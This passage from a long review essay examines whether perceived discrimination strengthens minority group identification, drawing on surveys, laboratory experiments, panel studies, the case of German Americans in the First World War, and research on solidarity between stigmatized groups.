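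Jasinskaja-Lahti, Celikkol and colleagues, in *When Psychological Contract Is Violated*, tested an extended version on 955 Russian speakers (482 in Estonia, 254 in Finland and 219 in Norway). They argued that countries that promote integration in effect promise minorities equal treatment in return for taking part in society. Discrimination breaks this promise, so it should reduce trust in the majority as well as identification with the nation.

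The survey fitted this account. Perceived discrimination correlated at −0.42 with national identification and −0.56 with trust. Participants also rated their warmth towards the majority from 0 to 100, and their ratings were about 8.2 points lower for each extra point of perceived discrimination on a five-point scale. In the researchers' model, weaker national identification accounted for 2.5 of those points, lower trust for 3.5, and a direct link between perceived discrimination and warmth for the remaining 2.2. Much of the hostility that Branscombe and colleagues linked to perceived prejudice may therefore come from losing trust and a sense of shared membership.

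The two models are compatible because the two identities were almost independent. Identification as Russian had a correlation of only −0.12 with identification as a member of Estonian, Finnish or Norwegian society, so people could stop identifying with the national society without identifying any more or less as Russian. But the survey gives little support to the claim that rejection strengthens minority identity, since perceived discrimination and identification as Russian had a correlation of just 0.07. Defenders of the rejection-identification model could reply that identification as Russian had little room to increase, because average agreement with the four statements about being Russian was already between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5.

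The survey also questioned people only once, so it can't rule out that people who never felt Estonian were quicker to see Estonians as hostile. Citizenship law may have influenced both answers. When Estonia regained its independence in 1991, it gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens before the Soviet occupation and to their descendants, which left most Russians there stateless.

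The survey also bears on the argument that people who recognize discrimination will organize against it. Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues asked participants whether they would defend the rights of Russian speakers in a public debate and speak up when they saw discrimination. Perceived discrimination had a positive direct link to willingness to act, at 0.23. But people who perceived more discrimination also identified less with the nation and trusted the majority less, and both were associated with less willingness to act. This indirect effect was −0.19, so the total effect was only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Discrimination could therefore leave people more hostile but no more likely to act against it. People who identified strongly as Russian were more willing to act, as Branscombe and colleagues would expect.

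### When people distance themselves from the stigmatized group

Some people respond to prejudice by pulling away from the group it targets, which challenges the rejection-identification model more directly. *Latinx Identity and Intersectional Responses to Stigma*, a 2021 study of Latinx undergraduates, describes members of such groups as having to choose between relying on the group for support and renouncing it to avoid the stigma.

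The first condition that favours distancing is being able to leave the group or hide membership in it. People in laboratory groups identify less with their group when its boundaries are permeable, and concealing membership can have a similar effect outside the laboratory. An unemployed man can avoid telling new acquaintances that he has no job, and he hopes to find one soon, so he has little reason to build his self-image around other unemployed people, however badly employers treat them.

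Another is accepting the stigma as deserved. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that the targets of prejudice respond differently depending on whom they blame. Those who blame others become suspicious or aggressive and identify more with their group, while those who blame themselves tend towards self-hatred and passivity, and may deny belonging to the group. If the unemployed man thinks that people without jobs are lazy, being rejected as one of them gives him a reason to insist that he is not like the rest.

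Bourguignon, Seron and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived group and personal discrimination*, suggest that the benefits of identification may not extend to groups that people define mainly by something negative, such as unemployed or obese people. They cite an argument by Crandall and others that the rejection-identification model works only for meaningful identities with some positive content. African Americans have a shared history and culture to take pride in, but it is less clear what unemployed people could take pride in as a group.

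Defenders can reply that none of this contradicts the model, which applies only where people regard the prejudice as illegitimate and cannot easily escape it. This is fair, but it narrows the model considerably. It also fits poorly with evidence from people who chose their stigma. In the experiment with body piercings, participants who expected discrimination identified more with other pierced people, although they could have taken the piercings out. Perhaps part of the appeal was being different from the mainstream, in which case disapproval would confirm what they valued.

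The reply does not apply to ethnic minorities who come to feel worse about their own group, since they cannot easily leave it. Karataş and colleagues surveyed 280 ethnic minority adolescents in Italy three times between October 2022 and January 2023. Their average age was 14, and about three-quarters were born in Italy. Those who reported more discrimination by other young people went on to feel more negative about their ethnic group, with a standardized effect of 0.14. Those who felt more negative about their group also went on to report more discrimination, with an effect of 0.12 to 0.13.

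These effects are small, and most of the adolescents had few negative feelings to begin with (averaging about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 4). But the pattern also appears outside Italy. *Within-Person Fluctuations in Ethnic–Racial Affect and Discrimination-Based Stress* cites a six-year study of Mexican-origin adolescents in which an increase in the discrimination a person experienced predicted less positive feelings about their ethnicity a year later.

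One possible explanation is that these adolescents had no other group to turn to. The participants in Italy came from families with roots in 53 countries, so many may have had few classmates who shared their background. Rejection by classmates may also hurt more than rejection by strangers, because adolescents spend so much time with their classmates and care what they think.

Defenders could also say that feeling bad about a group is different from identifying with it less. A girl may wish she were not Moroccan and still think of herself as Moroccan above all. That distinction is sound, but the 2002 study of women and men counted liking and pride as identification. Defenders who accept that measure when those feelings rise with discrimination should also accept it when they fall.

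### Personal experience and beliefs about the group

Whether discrimination strengthens identity may depend on whom people think it affects. Bourguignon and colleagues separated personal from group discrimination in surveys of 269 African immigrants and 178 women in Belgium. They asked the immigrants, for instance, whether they had met with difficulties because they were African (personal discrimination) and whether people in Belgium often despise Africans (group discrimination). Participants also completed the standard self-esteem scale and a set of statements about identification with their group.

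Personal and group discrimination had opposite relationships with self-esteem when the researchers analysed them together. Among the Africans, the coefficient was −0.17 for personal discrimination and +0.20 for group discrimination. Among the women, the coefficients were −0.14, which narrowly missed significance, and +0.20. Among African immigrants who reported the same amount of personal discrimination, those who thought Belgians treated Africans in general much worse had higher self-esteem on average.

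This does not mean that group discrimination is good for people. Bourguignon and colleagues suggest that people who see their whole group as mistreated may feel less alone or less responsible for their own setbacks. They also suggest that these people may compare themselves with other members and feel they have done well despite the mistreatment. This last explanation fits the method particularly well, because when personal discrimination is held constant, the people who see the most discrimination against the group are also those who think they have escaped more of it than others have.

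Only personal discrimination went with stronger identification. The correlation was 0.18 among the Africans and 0.20 among the women, while the correlations for group discrimination were 0.08 and 0.09, and neither was significant. Bourguignon and colleagues regard this as support for the rejection-identification model, and one result does fit it. Adding identification to the analysis made the link between personal discrimination and self-esteem slightly more negative in both samples, as the model predicts, although the change only approached significance. Multiplying the link between discrimination and identification by the link between identification and self-esteem suggests that identification offset between a sixth and a fifth of the harm to self-esteem.

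The rejection-identification model is about pervasive prejudice, which makes the absence of a link with group discrimination harder to explain. Believing that Belgians often despise Africans is surely closer to perceiving pervasive prejudice than remembering being left out is. The identity-first view explains the difference more easily. Strong and weak identifiers should give similar answers about whether Africans in Belgium face discrimination, because that is largely common knowledge. Identification has more influence on whether someone sees a particular snub as racist, because that is a matter of interpretation.

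Defenders could answer that rejection has to be personal before it changes which group people feel they belong to. This would fit the 1999 results but not the 2002 results for women, perhaps because the questions differed. Bourguignon and colleagues mostly asked whether people saw themselves as members of the group, not whether they liked belonging to it. Personal discrimination may remind people which group they belong to without making them happier about it.

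### Whether identification protects people or exposes them

McCoy and Major (2003) used two experiments to challenge the rejection-identification model's claim that identifying with a group protects well-being. They argued that an insult to a group hurts most when the group is an important part of the hearer's identity.

In the first experiment, women received a negative evaluation from a man who was either sexist or not. Women who identified weakly with their gender had higher self-esteem when the evaluator was sexist, presumably because they could dismiss his opinion as sexist. Women who identified strongly had the same self-esteem whether or not the evaluator was sexist.

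In the second study, Latino students read evidence that discrimination against Latinos was either pervasive or rare. Among those who read that it was pervasive, students who identified strongly with their ethnic group had lower self-esteem and felt more depressed than those who identified weakly, because they were more likely to see the prejudice as a threat to themselves.

The second experiment is more damaging to the model because strong identifiers ended up worse off than weak ones. In the earlier equation, *b*, the link between identification and well-being, was negative in the situation where it must be positive for the model to hold.

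The experiment by Major, Quinton and Schmader supports the same conclusion. After the ambiguous remark about the marker, strong identifiers who blamed discrimination had lower self-esteem (−0.42), while weak identifiers who did so had higher self-esteem (+0.42). Identification made no such difference after the neutral or the blunt remark, so a strong identity may hurt self-esteem most when people are unsure whether they have faced prejudice.

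Other results are mixed. In Eccleston and Major's survey, students who blamed discrimination more also tended to think it more harmful, but the link was weaker among strong identifiers (0.22) than weak ones (0.49). Identification may therefore reduce the perceived harm, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The review *Race-based trauma and post-traumatic growth through identity transformation* cites a large study in which strong racial identification worsened the effects of discrimination on the mental health of Native Americans and Latinos, while moderate identification reduced them among Asian and Black Americans.

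Timing may explain some of the conflict between experiments and surveys. Eccleston and Major suggest that a strong identity makes people more vulnerable at first but later gives them emotional and practical support from other group members. Experiments would mostly detect the early harm, while surveys would mostly detect the later benefit. This is the defenders' best reply, but surveys of well-being are hard to interpret because happier people may find it easier to identify with their group.

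Results also depend on which part of identification researchers measure. In McCoy and Major's work, people who considered the group important had lower self-esteem when they faced discrimination, but how much they liked the group made no difference. A defender of the rejection-identification model could say that belonging and mutual support protect people, and that neither measure captures these. The defender would then need to show that discrimination strengthens those ties in particular.

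Major, Quinton and Schmader tested both halves of the model on the same women, measuring their gender identification and self-esteem before and after they learned that they would not be leader. The remarks about the marker did not significantly change identification, although it moved in the predicted direction. Women who blamed discrimination more came to identify more strongly with women (0.26), as the rejection-identification model predicts, but self-esteem did not rise with identification. The second measurement came within the same laboratory session, so the experiment cannot rule out a benefit that takes weeks or months of other people's support to build.

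## What experiments and repeated surveys show about cause and effect

Experiments give the strongest evidence on whether discrimination strengthens identification, identification makes people notice more discrimination, or both. But few experiments change how much discrimination people expect and then measure their identification. Panel surveys are less conclusive. Historical episodes in which hostility rose suddenly are harder to interpret, but they cover decades, while experiments cover minutes.

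### Experiments that raise expected discrimination

An experiment on people with body piercings comes closest to a direct test. *Rebels with a Cause* (Jetten, Branscombe and colleagues, 2001) reports two studies. In the first, which was correlational, participants who perceived more discrimination tried harder to set their group apart from the mainstream, and their stronger identification with the group statistically explained the link. In the second study, an experiment, participants led to expect discrimination identified more with other pierced people. Because the researchers controlled that expectation, a strong identity beforehand cannot explain the result.

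It is unclear whether this applies to most minorities. In a 2022 paper listed in Exaly, a publications database, Jetten and others reported a similar effect among believers in conspiracy theories. Perceived discrimination from people in power strengthened their identification as "conspiracy theorists", but perceived discrimination from the general public did not. Both groups partly define themselves against the mainstream or the powerful, so hostility from those they oppose confirms what they already think.

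The experimental evidence is weaker for women, who do not join their group in order to be different. In the experiment by Major, Quinton and Schmader, women who were given hints that a grader was sexist identified more strongly with their gender, as the rejection-identification model predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Defenders of the model can fairly reply that one sexist grader is not pervasive prejudice, but then the experiment neither supports nor refutes the model for the kind of group it was meant to describe. The large meta-analyses of discrimination experiments do not fill this gap, because they pooled effects on well-being, not on identification.

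### Experiments on political attitudes

Political scientists have run larger experiments with Latinos and Asian Americans, using the kind of prejudice people encounter in the news or in conversation. These experiments mostly concern party choice and policy, and none of the three sets below reports whether the treatment changed ethnic identification.

Pérez (2015), in *Politicians’ trash-talk about immigration means that Latinos become less politically trusting*, describes an experiment inside a national survey. The sample was 1,203 Latino adults, according to Vanderbilt University's *Harsh immigration rhetoric pushes Latinos away* (2016). Participants first said how important being Latino was to their identity. Later, Pérez randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group read nothing, another read a statement in which an unnamed member of Congress drew attention to illegal immigration,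 and the third read a version that also made negative claims about illegal immigrants.

The hostile statement increased the differences between strong and weak identifiers. Strong identifiers became more supportive of voting for Latino candidates and of teaching Latino children Spanish. They also became more inclined to favour Latinos over other people, while weak identifiers became less inclined to do so. After the hostile statement, weak identifiers had a 26% probability of trusting the government most of the time, compared with 18% for strong identifiers. There was no such gap in the other two conditions. Most of these reactions were strongest among people born abroad and had faded by the third generation.

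Pérez measured identity only before the statement, so his experiment does not show, as he concludes, that such rhetoric makes Latinos think of themselves as Latinos rather than as, say, Catholics or working-class people. It does show that people who already identified strongly rallied to the group and that people who identified weakly backed away from it. The second reaction is closer to distancing than to rejection-identification. Strong identifiers also became no more hostile to White or Black Americans, although the rejection-identification model predicts hostility towards the dominant group. One politician's remarks may have been too little to turn them against White people in general.

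In *Social Exclusion and Political Identity*, Kuo, Malhotra and Mo tested the effect of a slight delivered in person. In late 2012, they invited 61 Asian and 53 White participants to a university laboratory, supposedly for a study of current events. A White assistant told randomly chosen participants that the study was only for US citizens, said she could not tell whether they were citizens, and asked if they were. Everyone then answered questions about the two main parties. White participants were asked the same question, which let the researchers subtract the effect of the awkwardness of being asked.

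Compared with its effect on White participants, the question moved Asian participants 13 points towards the Democrats on a 0-to-100 index, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 25 points. Party identification itself moved by 10 points, but this was not statistically significant, even with one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach.

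The researchers did not ask about racial identity afterwards because they thought the question would prime participants and inflate the effects. A shift towards the Democrats does not show that racial identity grew stronger. An Asian American who has just had her citizenship questioned may decide that Republicans are unfriendly to people like her without feeling any more Asian than before.

One result suggests a different reaction. The researchers asked participants to name as many US politicians as they could, expecting that people whose nationality had been questioned would want to prove how American they were. Relative to White participants, the question about nationality led Asian participants to name about six more. If the researchers' reasoning is right, the slight made them assert their American identity rather than turn to their Asian one, and people may defend whichever identity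 has just been challenged.

Hopkins, Kaiser and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,528 people for *Does Perceiving Discrimination Influence Partisanship among U.S. Immigrant Minorities?* Four used students, and the fifth used national samples of 820 Latino and 721 Asian American adults. In most of the experiments, some participants read a mock news article headed "Bias Against Asians Is Alive", or a matching one about Latinos, while the others read about a tortoise. None of them changed party identification or feelings about the parties and their candidates.

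The null result looks decisive because the samples were large, but the article was a weak treatment. In the national experiment it raised perceived discrimination against the group by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Perceived group discrimination and partisanship had a correlation of about 0.25 in the same survey. Even if discrimination caused that entire correlation, the expected shift in partisanship would be:

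0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 standard deviations

Reliably detecting an effect that small would take more than 12,000 participants. The article may have had a larger effect at first, since the researchers measured perceived discrimination much later in the questionnaire, but the study would still have had too few participants unless that effect was several times larger.

By the same calculation, using the correlation of 0.26 from the 1999 study, an article of this strength would raise identification by about 0.05 standard deviations at most. An experiment in which people read something for a few minutes will therefore usually find no effect, whether or not years of discrimination strengthen identity.

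Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Kuo and colleagues partly because a slight from a real person, which Kuo's participants experienced, is more immediate than the article about strangers that their own participants read. The article clearly raised perceived discrimination against the group, but it had no detectable effect on how much discrimination Latinos thought they faced personally, and only a small one among Asian Americans. Among the African immigrants and women whom Bourguignon and colleagues surveyed in Belgium, only perceived personal discrimination was associated with stronger identification, so an article about the group may do little to change the belief that is linked to identification.

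They also say partisanship may shape perceptions of discrimination. Committed Democrats may be quicker to see prejudice against their group, as people who identify strongly with their group seem to be.

### What repeated surveys can establish

Researchers usually analyse panel surveys with a cross-lagged model, which predicts each measure on the second occasion from both measures on the first:

- later identification = *s* × earlier identification + *p* × earlier discrimination
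- later discrimination = *t* × earlier discrimination + *q* × earlier identification

Here *s* and *t* describe how stable each measure is. The rejection-identification model predicts a positive *p*, and the identity-first view predicts a positive *q*.

But stable differences between people can make both positive even when neither measure affects the other. Suppose that some students are more involved in their ethnic community than others, year after year, and that this involvement makes them both identify more strongly and report more discrimination. Let identification correlate at 0.49 with itself a year later, and discrimination at 0.25 with itself. Let the two measures correlate at 0.35 with each other, both in the same year and a year apart. These figures are invented, but they are what stable involvement could produce. The standard formula then gives:

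- *p* = (0.35 − 0.49 × 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35²) = 0.20
- *q* = (0.35 − 0.25 × 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35²) = 0.30

A researcher would report that discrimination and identity strengthen each other and that identity has the larger effect. Both findings would be false.

Bracegirdle, Reimer and colleagues (2023) note in *The Socialization of Perceived Discrimination in Ethnic Minority Groups* that members of disadvantaged groups who have more contact with their own group tend to perceive more discrimination, while those who have more contact with the advantaged group tend to perceive less. Contact with their own group could plausibly strengthen identification as well.

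A within-person analysis compares people with their own usual levels of discrimination and identification, so stable differences between people cannot explain its results, but events that change both still could. The interval between surveys also affects what a study can detect. *Within-Person Fluctuations in Ethnic–Racial Affect and Discrimination-Based Stress* cites a diary study in which African American adolescents reported an average of 2.4 racially discriminatory events a day, and these events predicted depressive symptoms the next day. If identity responds as quickly, an annual survey could miss the response, and a two-year study could just as easily miss a change that builds up over many years.

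Comparing models that assume different causal directions seldom shows which direction is right. *Understanding Ingroup Identification and Intergroup Threat Dynamics in Multiethnic Contexts* illustrates this with a related question, whether identity leads people to see other groups as a threat or the reverse. Adding paths from identity to later threat and anxiety improved the fit significantly, but the comparative fit index stayed at 0.964. A model with the paths reversed fitted better, and in it, people who felt that another group threatened their values had a stronger ethnic identity later. A model with paths in both directions fitted best.

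### Panel surveys of students and adolescents

The panel survey most favourable to the rejection-identification model is *A longitudinal investigation of the rejection-identification hypothesis* (Ramos, Cassidy and colleagues, 2012), which followed 113 international students for two years. Perceived discrimination predicted later identification with the minority group, but identification did not predict later discrimination. The study divided identification into three dimensions, which were how far people see themselves as members of the group, how much they value it and how attached they feel to it. Discrimination affected the first of these, the cognitive dimension. This fits the suggestion that discrimination can remind people which group they belong to without making them happier about it.

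The failure to find the reverse effect is less informative, because a study of 113 people would detect a standardized effect of 0.10 less than one time in five. In Sellers and Shelton's survey of 267 African American students, racial centrality did predict later reports of discrimination. The two groups may also differ in how settled their identities are. Many international students become a minority only when they move abroad, so their identity as outsiders is still forming. African American students have usually had a racial identity since childhood, so another slight may change it less.

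A larger survey found no effect over time. *Changes in Turkish- and Resettler-origin Adolescents’ Acculturation Profiles of Identification* followed students in Germany for three years. Resettlers are people of German descent whose families came from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The researchers sorted students into profiles by how strongly they identified with their ethnic group and with Germany, then tested whether discrimination predicted moves between profiles among 1,016 ethnic minority students.

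Students who reported more discrimination at the start were less likely to have a profile with medium or low ethnic identification than an integrated one (odds ratio 0.65). A single survey of these students would have seemed to support the rejection-identification model, but discrimination did not predict who later changed profile. Discrimination may have had its effect before the study began, or some third factor may explain the initial link. The test was also coarse, because a student's ethnic identity could grow considerably without moving her into another profile.

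By contrast, *Within-Person Fluctuations in Ethnic–Racial Affect and Discrimination-Based Stress* reports that, in the six-year study of Mexican-origin adolescents, increases in a person's experience of discrimination predicted less positive feelings about their ethnicity and a less settled sense of what it meant to them. This does not directly contradict Ramos and colleagues, because an adolescent can become more aware of being Mexican American while feeling worse and less certain about it. But an identity that discrimination had made more prominent would then give her little protection.

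Most of these participants were students in relatively safe countries. Repeated surveys are much harder where discrimination is most severe. *Minority Ingroup Identification* (Maaitah, 2024) tested the rejection-identification model among groups that included Mexican migrants in the United States, Syrian refugees in Germany and Palestinians under Israeli occupation. Participants' fear of prosecution made it almost impossible to follow them over time, so each survey took place only once. Discrimination was associated with distress throughout, but group identification fully accounted for this link in some samples, partly accounted for it in others, and had no significant role in the rest.

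### German Americans around the First World War

Germans were the largest immigrant group in the United States before the First World War, and most Americans regarded them as well integrated. After the country entered the war in 1917, crowds forced German Americans to buy war bonds or kiss the flag, and a mob in Illinois lynched a German named Robert Prager. This hostility came from the war and not from a sudden change in how German Americans behaved. The episode therefore avoids a problem with most surveys, where a minority's own behaviour may affect how others treat it.

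Many German Americans responded by becoming less visibly German. In the 1930 census, sons born to German immigrants after 1917 had less distinctively German names than those born earlier. Among 16 immigrant groups, Germans went from having the ninth least distinctive names before the war to the second least distinctive after it. Names changed partly because the least assimilated Germans left the country. But even within families that stayed, sons born after 1917 had less German names than their older brothers, and the shift was larger in states with more reported harassment. Germans' petitions for citizenship also rose to more than double their pre-war average.

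Other German Americans moved away from the hostility. *Discrimination, Migration, and Economic Outcomes* found that Germans were especially likely to leave counties with high war casualties, where newspapers also reported more anti-German slurs. It also found that those who moved had worse jobs after the war.

The response was different when states took German out of their schools. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools, and Indiana and Ohio passed laws aimed specifically at German. In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) compared children who lived near the borders of these two states with children across the border in Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. She used linked census records and the army's Second World War enlistment records to study how they behaved as adults.

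Her method, difference-in-differences, compares the gap between younger and older German Americans in a state with the ban to the same gap in a state without it. In an invented example, German Americans in Ohio who were at school under the ban are 4 percentage points more likely than older ones to marry other German Americans, while in Michigan, which had no ban, the younger group is 3 points less likely to do so than the older one. The estimated effect of the ban is 4 − (−3) = 7 points. The method assumes that without the ban, the gap would have been the same in both states.

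Fouka found that the ban made the children of German immigrants 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within the group. It also made them 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, and the later journal version, *Backlash* (Fouka, 2020), also reports that they volunteered less. They gave their own children more distinctively German names, a shift equivalent to switching from Ted to Adelbert. Lost education does not explain these results, since the ban slightly increased the years children spent at school.

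The backlash depended heavily on family and community. It was stronger in counties with more Lutherans, whose church had promoted schooling in German, and in places with fewer Germans. It was weaker among people with only one German parent, and on some measures the ban had the opposite effect on them. Averaged across people with one or two German parents, the ban produced no clear assimilation, but it widened the gap between the two groups. In Pérez's experiment, reading a politician's attack also made strong and weak identifiers diverge, although that change took only minutes.

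Wartime hostility made German Americans hide their background, while a school ban born of the same hostility strengthened their German identity. One likely reason for the difference is that outward signs of loyalty could stop the harassment. People who bought war bonds or spoke well of the country were less likely to become targets, which gave German Americans an incentive to change how they behaved. Prejudice that does not depend on behaviour creates no such incentive. German Americans could also blend in more easily than minorities whom strangers can identify by sight.

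After the ban, parents could not keep German in the classroom, but they could teach their children German ways at home or through the church. Fouka (2023) presents figures on Sunday-school pupils and German-language services as evidence that families and churches made up for the lost schooling. This would at first only restore German identity to its previous level. Fouka argues that identity can rise above that level because children also influence one another. If more of a child's friends keep a German identity, the child gains more socially from keeping one too, and the combined effect of this teaching and peer influence can exceed what the school used to achieve.

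This explanation does not require anyone to feel rejected. Parents who cared about German culture might have reacted the same way if a school had dropped German to save money. The study is therefore good evidence that suppressing a culture can strengthen it, but weaker evidence for the psychological process in the rejection-identification model.

The outcomes also differ, and none of them measures identification directly. A name or a citizenship application is public, and a father who calls his son George may feel as German as ever. Choice of spouse is a better sign of attachment, though it also depends on whom people meet and who will accept them. Reluctance to volunteer might reflect resentment of the United States or unwillingness to fight relatives. The two responses could therefore have come from people whose inner attachment hardly changed.

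Such laws also don't usually cause a backlash. According to a summary by SIOE, an academic society for institutional economics, a study of immigrant children in general found that English-only school laws had, on average, very little effect on their English, their time at school or their service in the Second World War. Fouka cites 19th-century France as a case where language policy did make the population more uniform.

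### The size of the effect and when it occurs

Discrimination probably does strengthen group identification in some people, but the average effect is likely small. Correlations from single surveys give a rough upper limit on the effect, unless an opposite effect hides part of it. They range from 0.07 among Russian speakers in Estonia, Finland and Norway to 0.26 among African Americans and 0.43 among Latino students. Part of each correlation probably arises because people who identify strongly with their group notice more discrimination, and part probably reflects involvement in the community. An average increase in identification of around 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived discrimination would fit most of this evidence. That figure is a judgement rather than an estimate from any one study, and the true average could be zero.

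A small average change can hide large changes in opposite directions. If discrimination raises identification by 0.4 standard deviations in half of a group and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the average rises by only 0.1, but the group becomes much more divided between committed members and those who want to leave. Reactions to Pérez's hostile statement and to the German ban both followed this pattern, which also explains why researchers who study different parts of the same minority could reach opposite conclusions.

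Discrimination seems most likely to strengthen group identity when people already value the group and have other members around them. It also seems more likely to do so when they experience the discrimination personally and could not end the hostility by changing their behaviour. They may see themselves more clearly as members of the group. It is less certain that they also become prouder of it, and the evidence suggests that adolescents feel worse.

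The evidence that identity also affects perceived discrimination is at least as good, so the most plausible view is that each influences the other. A stronger test would use a longer or more personal treatment than a single article, and would measure identification beforehand and again some days afterwards. Kuo and colleagues worried that asking identity questions in the same session would affect the answers, and the delay would reduce that risk. It would also show whether any increase in identification lasts long enough for support from other group members to make a difference.

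## Whether shared discrimination unites different mistreated groups

A stronger group identity can unite mistreated people or divide them, depending on which group they identify with. If prejudice makes the Welsh-speaking student identify more with Welsh speakers, the Polish speakers in her town remain outsiders and could become rivals. She could instead come to identify with everyone who is treated worse because of their language, including the Polish speakers. The rejection-identification model predicts that people will identify more strongly with a group, but not which group.

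### International students

Schmitt, Spears and Branscombe (2003), in *Constructing a minority group identity out of shared rejection*, studied international students from 32 countries. The students had no single language, religion or history in common, but local people could treat all of them as foreigners. Those who perceived more prejudice had lower well-being. They also identified more strongly with other international students, but no more strongly with their home countries. Identifying with other international students was associated with higher self-esteem and so offset some of the harm, as in the 1999 study of African Americans.

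The category "international student" means little outside the host country. Exclusion probably helped make it meaningful by giving people from 32 countries a shared experience. Convenience may also have contributed, since a student may have few compatriots nearby but many other foreign students.

The study was correlational, so students who already spent their time with other foreigners may have heard more about prejudice. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the two-year survey by Ramos and colleagues, perceived discrimination came before stronger identification. A bigger limitation is that international students have little reason to look down on one another, while established minorities may have old grievances and competing interests that could make a shared label harder to accept.

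### Evidence for solidarity between racial minorities

Stigma-based solidarity means that a mistreated group feels warmer towards another group because both are mistreated. Craig and Richeson (2012), in *Coalition or Derogation?*, pointed out that existing theories made opposite predictions about it. According to research on social identity threat, discrimination lowers the value of a group, and members may restore that value by looking down on others. In one study they describe, clinical psychologists read that medical doctors had a poor opinion of them. The psychologists then rated social workers, but not doctors, as less professional. The common ingroup identity model, by contrast, implies that discrimination could lead people to see their own group and another minority as part of a larger disadvantaged group, and so to like that minority more.

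Craig and Richeson first looked at a national survey of 756 Black and 757 Latino Americans. People who thought their own group faced more discrimination also thought the other group did (correlations of 0.48 among Black respondents and 0.40 among Latinos), but they felt no closer to that group (0.03 and −0.06). Personal experience of discrimination was linked to feeling slightly closer to the other group among Black respondents (0.12) but not among Latinos (−0.02).

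In a second survey, Latinos who had been treated unfairly gave what they thought was the main reason. Those who named their ethnicity or skin colour were more likely than those who named gender, age or something else to say that Latinos' success depends on African Americans also doing well. The correlation was only 0.075, so the reason people named accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in their answers about shared success.

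The researchers then ran four experiments. In the first, 32 Asian American women read an article about either pervasive discrimination against Asian Americans or left-handedness. Those who read about discrimination saw Asian and Black Americans as more similar, by one point on a seven-point scale, and agreed less with negative statements about Black people. The next two experiments used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair faces from each group with good or bad words. Asian Americans who read about discrimination against their group showed less automatic bias against Black people, whether the comparison was with White or Asian faces. In the last experiment, Latinos who read about discrimination against Latinos also saw themselves as more similar to Black people and were more positive about them.

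All four experiments succeeded, but each had only 25 to 36 participants. With so few people split into two groups, a simple comparison is statistically significant only if the groups differ by about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations or more, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. The treatment was also mild. A similar mock article in Hopkins and colleagues' national experiment raised perceived discrimination by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so it is hard to see how such an article could change attitudes toward a different group by 0.8.

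Another doubt is that some participants in the Latino experiment may simply have been more generous to everyone. After reading about discrimination, participants rated Black people 0.90 points warmer on a seven-point scale, Latinos 0.84 points warmer and White people 0.78 points warmer. Craig and Richeson treat the last difference as no effect because it was not significant, but with 25 participants it is indistinguishable from the other two. The result also does not support the rejection-identification model's prediction of hostility towards the dominant group.

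A later study, *Relations among Marginalized Groups* (Craig and Brown, 2024), provides some evidence that the pattern exists outside the laboratory. It reports that Asian Americans' own experiences of discrimination at work are also associated with more positive attitudes toward Black Americans.

### Evidence that discrimination divides

The contrary evidence comes from 1940s surveys that Craig and Brown cite. In these surveys, Catholic and Jewish Americans who perceived more discrimination against their own religion had more negative attitudes toward Black Americans.

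*Do unto others as others have done unto you?* (Craig, DeHart and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments in which White women who read about sexism then favoured White people over Black and Latino people more than White women who did not. The bias appeared in what the women said about the groups in two experiments and on a measure of automatic bias in the third. In one experiment, giving some women a chance to affirm the value of their own group reduced the bias. This fits the idea that the women were defending a threatened identity, since people who already feel good about their group have less need to look down on another.

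Racial minorities can respond in a similar way. According to Pacific Standard's *Standing Up for My Group by Kicking Yours*, Craig and Richeson later found in two large surveys and an experiment that African Americans, Asian Americans and Latinos supported gay equality less if they believed their ethnic group suffered discrimination. The researchers suggested that hurtful personal experiences might create more sympathy than a general sense that one's race has been wronged. Personal and group discrimination also had different effects on identification among African immigrants and women in Belgium.

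Groups may also compete over who has suffered more, which Noor and colleagues call competitive victimhood. Craig and Brown define it as efforts to establish that one's own group is more marginalized than an adversary. Unlike ordinary prejudice, it does not require thinking badly of the other group's abilities or character. People may accept that the other group has suffered and still resent its claim to sympathy.

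Some experiments have found a possible first step towards such competition. When lower-class White Americans read about racial inequality, they reported more discrimination against people of their own class. When upper-class people of color read about class inequality, they reported more racial discrimination. Craig and Brown say this could lead to solidarity if people see the experience as shared, or divide the groups if they compete over which is more marginalized. The experiments do not show which outcome is more common. The idea of competitive victimhood also concerns adversaries, so it may not apply to the many minorities that are not in conflict with one another.

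The effect of shared discrimination seems to depend on whether people see the other group as hostile. Craig and Brown describe research by Warner and others in which people who thought about the lessons of their own group's past mistreatment felt a stronger moral duty to help other marginalized groups. This effect reversed if they thought the other group was hostile to their own.

### Whether the groups must face the same kind of prejudice

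Craig and Richeson have proposed that solidarity is more likely when two groups are stigmatized on the same dimension. Asian and Black Americans both face prejudice over race, whereas White women face it over gender and Black men over race. Groups stigmatized on the same dimension already share a category, such as "racial minority". In the Netherlands, people of Turkish and Moroccan descent, who are mostly Muslim, are more positive about each other than about Surinamese or Antillean people.

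This rule fits most of the findings above, but it rests largely on comparisons between separate experiments with different participants and questions. In the experiments that found division, participants also belonged to a dominant group, since white women are dominant by race and straight Black people by sexuality. Asian and Latino participants who were asked about Black Americans did not belong to the dominant racial group. The apparent effect of sharing a dimension could therefore come from whether participants belong to the group with power over the other.

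Alternatively, the dimension may matter only because it makes similarities easier to see. If so, pointing out similarities should create solidarity even between groups that face different kinds of prejudice. *Solidarity Through Shared Disadvantage* (Cortland, Craig and colleagues, 2017) tested this in five experiments.

The first two experiments asked straight Black participants about same-sex marriage, before it was legal across the United States. In one, describing it as a civil rights issue "exactly like" the one Black Americans had faced raised support from 4.82 to 5.74 on a seven-point scale, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the other, replacing "gay rights issue" with "civil rights issue" raised support from 4.13 to 6.01. That is a very large effect for a one-word change, and the experiment had only 35 participants.

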